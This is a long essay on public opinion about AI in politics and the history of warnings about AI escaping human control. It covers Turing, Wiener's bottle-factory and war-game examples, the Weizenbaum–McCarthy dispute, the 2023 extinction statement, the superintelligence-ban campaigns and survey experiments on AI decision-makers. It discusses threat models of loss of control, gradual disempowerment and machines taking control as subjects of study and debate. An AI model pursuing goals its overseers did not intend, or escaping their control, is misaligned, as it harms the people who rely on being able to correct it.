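Americans had grown more worried before the July attack. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But the share who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025 before rising to 39 percent, according to Gallup (2026). *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac found an 11-point increase on a similar question in the year to March 2026.

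Some pollsters repeated a question after July. The table includes one of these repeated questions, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares responses from September 2026 with those from 2023.

| Question | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in respondents' daily lives | Birnbaum; Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
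| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (voters) | CNA | Roughly the same share (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (voters) | CNA | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | The Straits Times | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
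| Concerned that AI will end humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

The incidents do not seem to have caused a general jump in fear. Quinnipiac's figure hardly moved between March and September, and the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same as 14 months earlier. The three-point rise in the negative view of AI's impact could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The baseline for that rise was also measured in August, after the July attack, so the change could reflect only the effect of later events.

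Large polls show that opposition to AI choosing military targets grew. But Birnbaum mentions reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Those reports are a more obvious reason for voters to change their minds than a hacking incident.

The 19-point rise among liberals is the largest change in the table, but the polls were three years apart and don't show when it happened. Conservatives' views did not change. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have helped to divide the two groups, but two polls are not enough to establish that. The size of the gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News reports that views do not closely follow party. Yet in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*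 (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 that AI would have consequences beyond our control. The 62 percent figure from October 2026 is not evidence that fear has fallen since then, because it comes from a question about the future of humankind and covers registered voters, not all adults.

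### Why the answers seem to conflict

Two directors of IE's research centre attributed their results to distrust of politicians. Diego Rubio linked the 2019 answers to growing mistrust of governments. Oscar Jonsson, commenting on the 2021 survey, wondered how many people know their member of parliament or what that member is doing. Distrust would explain why AI polls well when a question names politicians as the alternative.

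Frustration with politics explains the other results less well. Nearly half of the participants in the 2026 Global Dialogue said that one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Yet hardly anyone chose to have AI govern, and few wanted another person to decide either, so they seem to want more power for themselves. Americans also distrust their politicians on AI. Sixty-seven percent disapprove of Trump's handling of it, and few think either party is better, but most Americans still want the government to keep AI under human control. IE's researchers noticed the same paradox in 2019, when people disillusioned with governments asked those governments to protect them from technology.

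People may distinguish between AI that helps and AI that takes over, which would explain more of the pattern. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI where it adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical where it replaces judgment or threatens rights. In the Global Dialogue, the same group of people answered questions about whether AI could make better decisions than their representatives and whether they wanted it to decide. At most about a tenth of those who believed AI could decide better wanted it to do so. Participants widely endorsed the view that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, an objection that would still apply if AI were more accurate.

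The Collective Intelligence Project calls the two options "democratic surrender" and "democratic empowerment", which makes the choice sound clearer than it is. About a quarter of participants would let an AI represent their arguments, and a third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than sit through a longer meeting. AI assistance can also carry authority, as Gaitana's summaries of bills would have. A public that refuses an AI ruler but welcomes AI assistance might therefore accept each step towards gradual disempowerment.

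People may also answer differently when the choice is real. Many Europeans liked the idea of AI in parliament, but few people have voted for AI candidates. Those campaigns were too obscure to be a good test, however. Nesta's workshops on Magic Notes suggest that a real example does not always make people less favourable. In the ABC poll, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society, yet 50 percent said it was good for them personally.

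The most alarming polls come largely from countries where people are unusually nervous about AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 62 percent of Britons said products and services that use AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent across 32 countries. Only 29 percent were excited, compared with an average of 51 percent. Britons and Americans also rejected the IE proposal in 2021, but so did most Dutch and German respondents, and the Japanese in the TrustTracker survey were no keener to let machines decide. National nervousness about AI therefore cannot fully explain the alarming results.

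Younger Europeans were the most supportive of AI members of parliament in 2021, but in the 2026 ABC poll 65 percent of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Young Americans may differ from young Europeans, or young people may have changed their minds since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when most respondents had to imagine talking to such a system. Asking the 2021 question again in the same countries would help show which explanation is right.

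## Seventy-five years of warnings and the first replies to them

Alan Turing voiced the fear that AI might escape human control on British radio in 1951, and some Americans expressed the same fear to pollsters in 2026. For most of the years in between, academics gave these warnings, and other researchers answered them in journals, reviews and letters. Since 2023 the heads of the largest AI companies have issued warnings too, so politicians now have to answer the people who build the systems.

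### Turing on the BBC

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, disputed the common belief that nobody could make a machine that thinks. Turing, a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, expected thinking machines to overtake "our feeble powers" before long, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He added that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines for fear of becoming their servants.

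Turing's remark was closer to a forecast than a warning. He did not explain what the machines would control or how they would gain control, and he did not ask anyone to prevent it. He expected opposition mainly from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

On the programme, a panel discussed each guest's talk. The panel's regular members included Max Newman and Michael Polanyi, both professors at Manchester, and the mathematician Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The first listeners therefore heard the idea of machines taking control as a subject for academic conversation, and nobody had to decide anything about it.

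### Wiener on machines that outrun their owners

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a much more detailed case. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on automation in Chicago, and the following May the journal *Science* published a version of the lecture as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

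Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to such things as the value and mobility of the pieces, and makes the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews earlier games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, Wiener wrote, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that its maker no longer had fully effective control of it.

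That sounds more serious than it was, since the programmer had only lost a board game. Wiener's argument about time is much stronger. He accepted that people might in principle understand everything a machine does, but argued that it can finish its task long before they work out how, when it is too late for criticism to change the result. He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he did not know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs.

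A legal right to overrule a machine is therefore not enough to control it, which is also the difficulty facing Albania's tender commissions.

Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants a wish exactly as spoken. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

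Wiener's most direct statement about power is a comparison with slavery. Slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful but completely obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both. He argued that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have controlled their less intelligent masters. As machines became more capable, he wrote, they would come closer to the dominance Butler had foreseen. The comparison is the weakest part of the article because it suggests that machines have wishes of their own, as slaves do, when the bottle factory can ruin its owner without any. Wiener didn't need it, and it made it easier for critics to accuse him of believing that machines have a will.

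He thought the human brain was far better than the machines of his day at the higher kinds of reasoning and would keep some advantage for a long time. He asked scientists to imagine as fully as they could where their new powers might lead, and to give up the naive assumption that faster progress is always better. He didn't call for a law or a halt to research.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the checkers program, and in September 1960 he published a refutation of the argument about it in *Science*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following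 the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

This answers the comparison with slaves well, but not the bottle factory example. A program that keeps making bottles is also following intentions somebody specified, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Both men could be right, because Samuel was explaining where a machine's aims come from and Wiener was asking whether the people who set those aims would see the consequences in time.

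Samuel kept to his view for at least two decades. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said it aimed to solve problems that people ought, in all justice, to delegate to machines. Two years later he explained his reasons more fully to the American business magazine *Fortune*. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel as saying that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it make in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a man years, not because it used any technique unknown to people.

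Samuel meant this as reassurance, but it also supports Wiener's argument. If a person would need years to repeat the analysis behind one move, nobody can check the move before the machine makes it, which doesn't matter in checkers but would in a missile system.

Samuel's better argument was that people cannot lose control of machines they must understand to build. He told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of intelligence than doing the intelligent thing oneself. Machines might one day change their own rules or design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, and people would learn more in the process. He admitted one possible exception, an artificial brain so complex that it could act independently, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. If the odds improved, he thought,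 it would be because people understood thinking better, which would also make them better able to control the machine.

This argument depends on the assumption that understanding has to come before capability. That assumption was reasonable in 1964, when researchers wrote most of a program's rules by hand. Developers of modern language models let the system adjust billions of numbers during training, and they can't explain in detail what most of those numbers do.

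Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised another of Wiener's papers as a level-headed assessment and contrasted it with the later article in *Science*. By then computers had taken over many more tasks, and Samuel feared that this would have greatly increased Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### How the business press took the warnings in 1964

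Burck sorted fears about computers into three kinds. He dismissed the fear of mass unemployment as the noisy belief of "offbeat groups". He took the other two more seriously. One was that computers would become so intelligent that most people would have an inferior role. The other was that people would let computers make important decisions for them, including moral and social ones.

On the last point he reported a recent article in *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They described a danger very close to what later researchers call gradual disempowerment. A computer gives a clean, consistent answer without hesitation or emotion, which can tempt people to treat the answer as complete and skip the judgment of values the problem requires. For example, planners might have a computer choose a highway's route from physical measurements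 and never ask whether the road would spoil the landscape. Johnson and Kobler also thought that computers encouraged people's tendency to escape responsibility. They warned that military systems might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide anything.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser gave a related reason for caution. He told Burck that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer has no emotions and works only on the problem it has been given. This does no harm in technical work with simple criteria for success, but it matters in government, where people expect a decision-maker to do the right thing in circumstances nobody anticipated.

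Burck called the warnings "a one-sided case". He complained that Johnson and Kobler had based them on supposition rather than experience, and had assumed that people would take the worst possible course. Some computer specialists joked that the two must think computer owners were either very stupid or determined to destroy themselves. Yet Burck also wrote that the warnings contained a valid point and that only fools would ignore them. He even took the existence of the warnings as evidence that people would listen. That is too optimistic, since people have ignored plenty of warnings that turned out to be right.

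Burck's main reassurance was competition. Businesses owned most computers, and he argued that nothing would make a company more vulnerable to clever rivals than leaving its decisions to a machine. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do exactly that, which seems likely once the software decides better than the staff. Burck's argument also leaves out public agencies, which have no competitors. For example, people who received wrong debt notices under Australia's Robodebt scheme could not take their welfare claims to another government.

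### Weizenbaum's case against handing over judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT became known for ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. He published his objections in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, said the book was about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do.

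The book is relevant to government because judging other people is one of those tasks. Weizenbaum recalled that John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford University's AI laboratory, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there is nothing. Weizenbaum thought computers might well reach correct decisions, but that people should still not let them decide.

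He had two reasons. The first was that a computer does not grow up as a human being. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quotes his own statement that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain, but that intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs because the computer would learn about the world through experiences unlike a person's. The second was that he feared patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves as objects for repair. He wrote that a surgeon has to treat a patient partly as an object while cutting but should never lose sight of the whole person, and that nobody should push patients into seeing themselves as objects.

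Weizenbaum also worried about whom computers would serve. The Defense Department was paying for speech recognition research, which he believed it saw as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. He expected large organisations, including the government, to use the technology for eavesdropping. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already sorting intercepted cables and telex messages by computer, and he thought only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. This is much closer to what Davidson and colleagues fear than to Turing's idea of machines taking control, because the danger comes from people in power who no longer need many people to listen in for them.

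### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy circulated a draft of a hostile review of the book in the spring of 1976. He thought the book used computing to support the view that science had given people a morally wrong picture of the world. He also thought it made extreme statements and then contradicted them. He linked its style and politics to the "new left", the radical movement of the 1960s, and suggested that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it.

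Weizenbaum answered on April 16. He compared the political label to the earlier use of "pinko" and "commie" to discredit opponents, and he called the remark about appointments indecent. McCarthy had found five main points in the book, and Weizenbaum fully accepted only one of them, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He denied claiming that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. He also denied being against science, and said he objected to treating it, or any other system of thought, as the only legitimate view of the world.

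Two days later, McCarthy (1976) conceded some points in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He agreed to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could put it more clearly, and to rephrase his comment on academic politics. He also admitted that he had been wrong to call science the main source of all knowledge, since people know many ordinary things without it. But he did not accept that computers could never understand people. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently from others, yet still develop a surprisingly similar view of it.

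That example is less convincing than it looks. It shows that a mind can learn a great deal through very few senses, but a deaf and blind child still has a human body and grows up among people who care for it. Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack those experiences.

McCarthy made a stronger case when he complained that Weizenbaum's moral terms were vague. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. He feared that such words would encourage people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work, and wondered what would happen if Senator Edward Kennedy read them. He had no computer therapist to recommend and thought the work premature, but he saw nothing immoral in trying to build one, provided that researchers took the usual medical precautions of testing whether it worked and what side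 effects it had.

Both men therefore worried about power falling into the wrong hands. Weizenbaum feared computers and the organisations that owned them, and McCarthy feared moral authorities who could stop research without having to say exactly what was wrong with it. McCarthy's test works fairly well for medicine, where a patient can refuse treatment and doctors can measure recovery. It works less well for a court, where a defendant cannot refuse the sentence and measuring the software's errors would not settle whether anyone had the right to put it in charge. On criminal sentences, most participants in the 2026 Global Dialogue essentially took Weizenbaum's position.

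McCarthy offered to debate these questions in person at MIT, without arguing about the Defense Department or anybody's politics. This would have improved the discussion, because much of their correspondence is about tone and misquotation. Weizenbaum had ended his reply by saying it was no wonder they talked past each other.

Other scientists were less hostile. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that some readers would find the book's description of computers alarming and that the rest could benefit from its moral challenge. The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg found both careful analysis and passionate pleading in it. According to a note in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the *New York Times Book Review* asked Lederberg for the piece and accepted it, but as far as he knew never printed it. Years later, after Weizenbaum criticised a book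 by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, the two sent *The New York Review of Books* a mocking letter signed "Ever yours, even as you are ever ours". Weizenbaum replied in print that the letter offended his sense of genuine discussion, and added that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years.

### Hawking, Musk and the open letters of 2015

The warnings reached a far larger audience in 2014, when celebrities took them up. In October the businessman Elon Musk said at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and suggested national or international regulation. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about his new communication software, which used a simple form of AI. He said such simple forms were very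 useful, but like Wiener he was concerned about a difference in speed. He feared that a later system could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people could not compete with it because they evolve slowly.

News reports concentrated on the demon and the end of the human race. Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, and several AI researchers thought the fear premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to the "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and named Musk and Hawking among them.

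Both men had also signed a much calmer open letter, published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It asked for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. Its signatories wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which is almost exactly Wiener's condition. They included many academics and also people inside the industry, such as the founders of the AI company DeepMind. A second letter, in July 2015, called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Governments could discuss this demand more easily than a general fear of AI, because it was about withholding one particular power from machines.

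### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the same institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. The signatories included Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Some early signatures were fake, which gave reporters an easy reason to doubt the letter.

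The letter drew criticism from opposite directions. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research the letter cited, objected that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm companies were already doing to workers and minorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and predicted that otherwise everyone on Earth would die. When a reporter put this prediction to the White House press secretary, people in the briefing room laughed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and no leading laboratory announced one.

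Two months later, in May 2023, Altman himself signed a warning, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, the first time the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly compared the risk from their own products to that of nuclear war. Other signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about its dangers.

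The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. It contained no explanation of how AI might cause extinction and no proposal for a particular law, which helps explain why company heads could sign it and keep building AI. Altman had gone slightly further two weeks earlier, when he told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful systems.

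Governments now responded seriously. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI. In November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI systems might cause serious or even catastrophic harm. President Joe Biden had just ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

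Passing legislation was harder. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had asked the Senate for regulation the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

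### A book and a ban

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI system, adjusting it automatically until its outputs score well, rather than designing it part by part, so nobody can be sure what it will pursue once it is much more capable than people. They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, would probably pursue goals incompatible with human survival. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

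This directly challenges Samuel's argument that people must understand an intelligent machine before they can build it. Critics concentrated on the further step from "nobody knows what the system will pursue" to "everyone dies". The book became a bestseller in the United States. *The Guardian*'s reviewer took its argument seriously, while *New Scientist*'s rejected its conclusion in the headline.

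The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Their concerns included human extinction and "disempowerment", and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, so the statement covers gradual dangers as well as sudden ones. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan.

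Many headlines put the royal couple first, which probably brought the statement to people who would not read about a group of computer scientists but left less space for the two conditions. The mix of signatories also made the demand hard to dismiss as partisan. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all acknowledged the danger by signing the sentence about extinction, did not sign the call for a ban, which would have committed them to stopping.

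### The developers ask for a slower pace

In 2026 people inside the companies began to make demands about the pace of AI development. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Amodei, still chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. Wiener had questioned the belief that faster is better back in 1960, but he did not run a company. Also in September, the United Nations Security Council received a briefing on AI, and Hinton and Bengio published a paper with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Academics and company leaders had signed a single sentence together in 2023, but in this longer paper senior people from two rival companies wrote with two of the industry's best-known critics.

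Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with the call for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea of guardrails for AI, though the White House later reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies' leaders can still decide how fast to go, but the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had said these leaders should not make that decision alone.

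## Experiments on AI decision-makers and on warnings

Survey experiments randomly assign the texts people read, so they show what shapes opinions about AI in government better than polls do. In most experiments on AI decision-makers, people rated a political process somewhat lower after learning that AI would run it. Fewer experiments have tested warnings. In the largest set, headlines about an AI catastrophe made readers think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make them less concerned about the harm AI does now.

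### One budget, decided in three ways

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how people judge a political decision when software makes it. In April 2019, 572 people in Germany read a text of about 250 words on the European Union's annual budget, then €160 billion. Everyone saw the same pie chart of how the money was divided, but each person was randomly given one of three versions of the last paragraph. EU politicians decided the budget in the first version, an AI system decided it alone in the second, and the system proposed a budget that the politicians passed in the third. The text made clear that the two versions with AI were hypothetical.

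Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether citizens had a say in the process, whether it was fair and appropriate, whether it would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted the result. The fully automated process scored lowest on average on all four measures. Compared with politicians alone, it scored about half a point lower on citizens' say, a third of a point lower on both fairness and acceptance, and 0.22 points lower on achieving goals.

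Starke and Lünich had expected AI to do better than politicians on goals and acceptance, because earlier studies had found that people see software as objective. But people were less willing to accept the same budget when they thought AI had drawn it up. This is a problem for promoters such as Matsuda, who assume that people will accept an AI politician once it makes good decisions.

The shared arrangement did much better. On citizens' say, it scored a quarter of a point lower than politicians deciding alone, but Starke and Lünich found no reliable difference on the other three measures. Participants noticed that politicians played a smaller part, rating their role at 3.41 out of 5 instead of 4.45, but still thought the process just as fair. The researchers suggest that people are reassured because politicians can change or overrule the software's proposals. If so, a human signature may reassure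 the public whether or not the signer can disagree. The tender commissions in Albania's planned procurement system would provide such a signature.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, 59 percent of whom had a degree, and they answered before ChatGPT was released. The EU budget is also an unusual case, because participants rated citizens' say in the process at only 1.90 out of 5 even with politicians in charge, which left little room for the rating to fall. People might react more strongly if software replaced a mayor they had elected.

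### Meetings run by AI

The founders of Gaitana gave their AI the more limited job of organising a discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people respond to AI in this kind of role, using a sample of 1,850 people in Germany selected to match the adult population. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks in a public discussion, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process.

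Giving the task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points and quality by 0.29. The estimate for interest is precise (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), but the effect may still be small.

The 0.30-point drop is small compared with how much the answers varied. Interest averaged 3.95 points with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.98, so AI lowered the average by about 15 percent of a standard deviation. The average would fall by the same amount if three people in ten lowered their answer by one point and the other seven kept theirs. Alternatively, suppose that the answers follow a bell curve and that exactly half of the people in a town are interested enough to attend a meeting run by humans. If the whole curve moves down by 0.15 standard deviations, 44 percent are still interested enough. Of 1,000 people invited, about 440 would be willing to come instead of 500,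 which an organiser would notice but which is far from a boycott.

Which people stay away from AI-run meetings may matter more than how many do. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, or who thought it could have a personality or a sense of morals, were about as interested in AI-run meetings as in human-run ones. Everyone else was less interested in the AI-run meetings. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fear a new divide in participation, in which people wary of AI withdraw and leave the discussion to those who like it. The problem would be worst at a meeting about whether the town should use AI at all.

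Participants were especially reluctant to let AI summarise contributions, structure arguments and combine opinions, which specialists consider its most promising uses. They minded AI fact-checking much less, though AI is less reliable at it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If the finding holds elsewhere, Gaitana's software did the jobs people least want AI to do when it sorted proposals and summarised bills.

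By contrast, people in an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues were more satisfied with AI mediation than with human mediation. They had tried AI mediation, whereas the German participants had only read a description of it. Experience may therefore make people more favourable to it, as Nesta's workshops on Magic Notes also suggest. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that someone deciding whether to attend a first meeting has no experience to draw on either.

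### Campaigning by chatbot

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) then studied election campaigns in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to each name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them. The researchers again randomly varied the text, this time by whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people and whether it would use a human or an AI chatbot.

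The chatbot made the contact less acceptable to people, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and lowered their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign by about half a point in both countries. It only slightly increased their sense that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds, by 0.19 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain. An open attempt to persuade them increased that sense by 0.87 and 0.79 points. People seem to have disliked the chatbot mainly because they thought it improper for a machine to do this work, and much less because they felt pressured.

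The researchers wrongly predicted that people would be less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human campaigner. The differences were 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in Britain, in opposite directions and far too small to distinguish from zero. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations leaned towards the chatbot, perhaps because they don't have to be polite to it. The researchers also predicted that combining AI with persuasion would have a worse effect than the separate effects of each added together. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in Britain the combined effect was less bad than the sum on four of the six measures.

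Politicians may lose little support because of this disapproval. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, recruited 4,451 Americans in June 2024 and told some of them that Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI to deceive voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that their own party had broken campaign norms, but they liked it no less than before. Independents did not change their opinion of either party. The organisation in the 2026 experiment was anonymous and opposed participants on an important issue, so they had no loyalty to it. A party leader who appoints an AI official might likewise lose fewer supporters than the general dislike of AI in politics suggests, though nobody has tested this.

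These penalties also depend on people knowing that AI is involved. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the style of people who had appeared on it. A cross-section of 948 Britons, who did not know which answers were real, rated ChatGPT's answers as more coherent, relevant and authentic. The advantage in authenticity was 0.66 standard deviations when people saw one answer at a time and 0.22 when they saw the two side by side. The comparison slightly favoured ChatGPT because the real speakers had been answering live on television.

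Afterwards, more than 85 percent of participants said anyone using AI in public debate should disclose it. A campaign could presumably avoid the penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured by not disclosing its use of AI, so someone would have to enforce a disclosure rule.

In both studies, people who already considered AI risky penalised it more. This does not show that warnings make the public less willing to accept AI in politics, because the researchers measured existing beliefs rather than changing them, and people who fear AI may differ from others in many ways. Testing the effect of warnings requires giving them to some people and not others.

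### The charge that warnings distract

The best-known experiments on warnings test an objection that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues raised against the 2023 pause letter. They argued that talk of hypothetical dangers draws attention away from present harms, and Bender and Alex Hanna repeated the point that year in *Scientific American*. The editors of *Nature* agreed, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their position).

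The objection is that attention, money and expertise are limited, and a story about machines taking over attracts more of all three than one about a faulty welfare calculation because it is more exciting. People who might have dealt with the faulty calculation then work on preventing a takeover instead, or at least hear less about the calculation. The critics have in mind cases like Robodebt, which hurt real people, involved no superintelligence and would have been fairly easy to stop.

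Some critics add that the harm falls on people who had no part in the discussion. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy groups in rich countries of trying to reduce future suffering while ignoring present suffering. It also argues that disinformation, which has already troubled politics in Kenya, would do far more damage in poorer countries.

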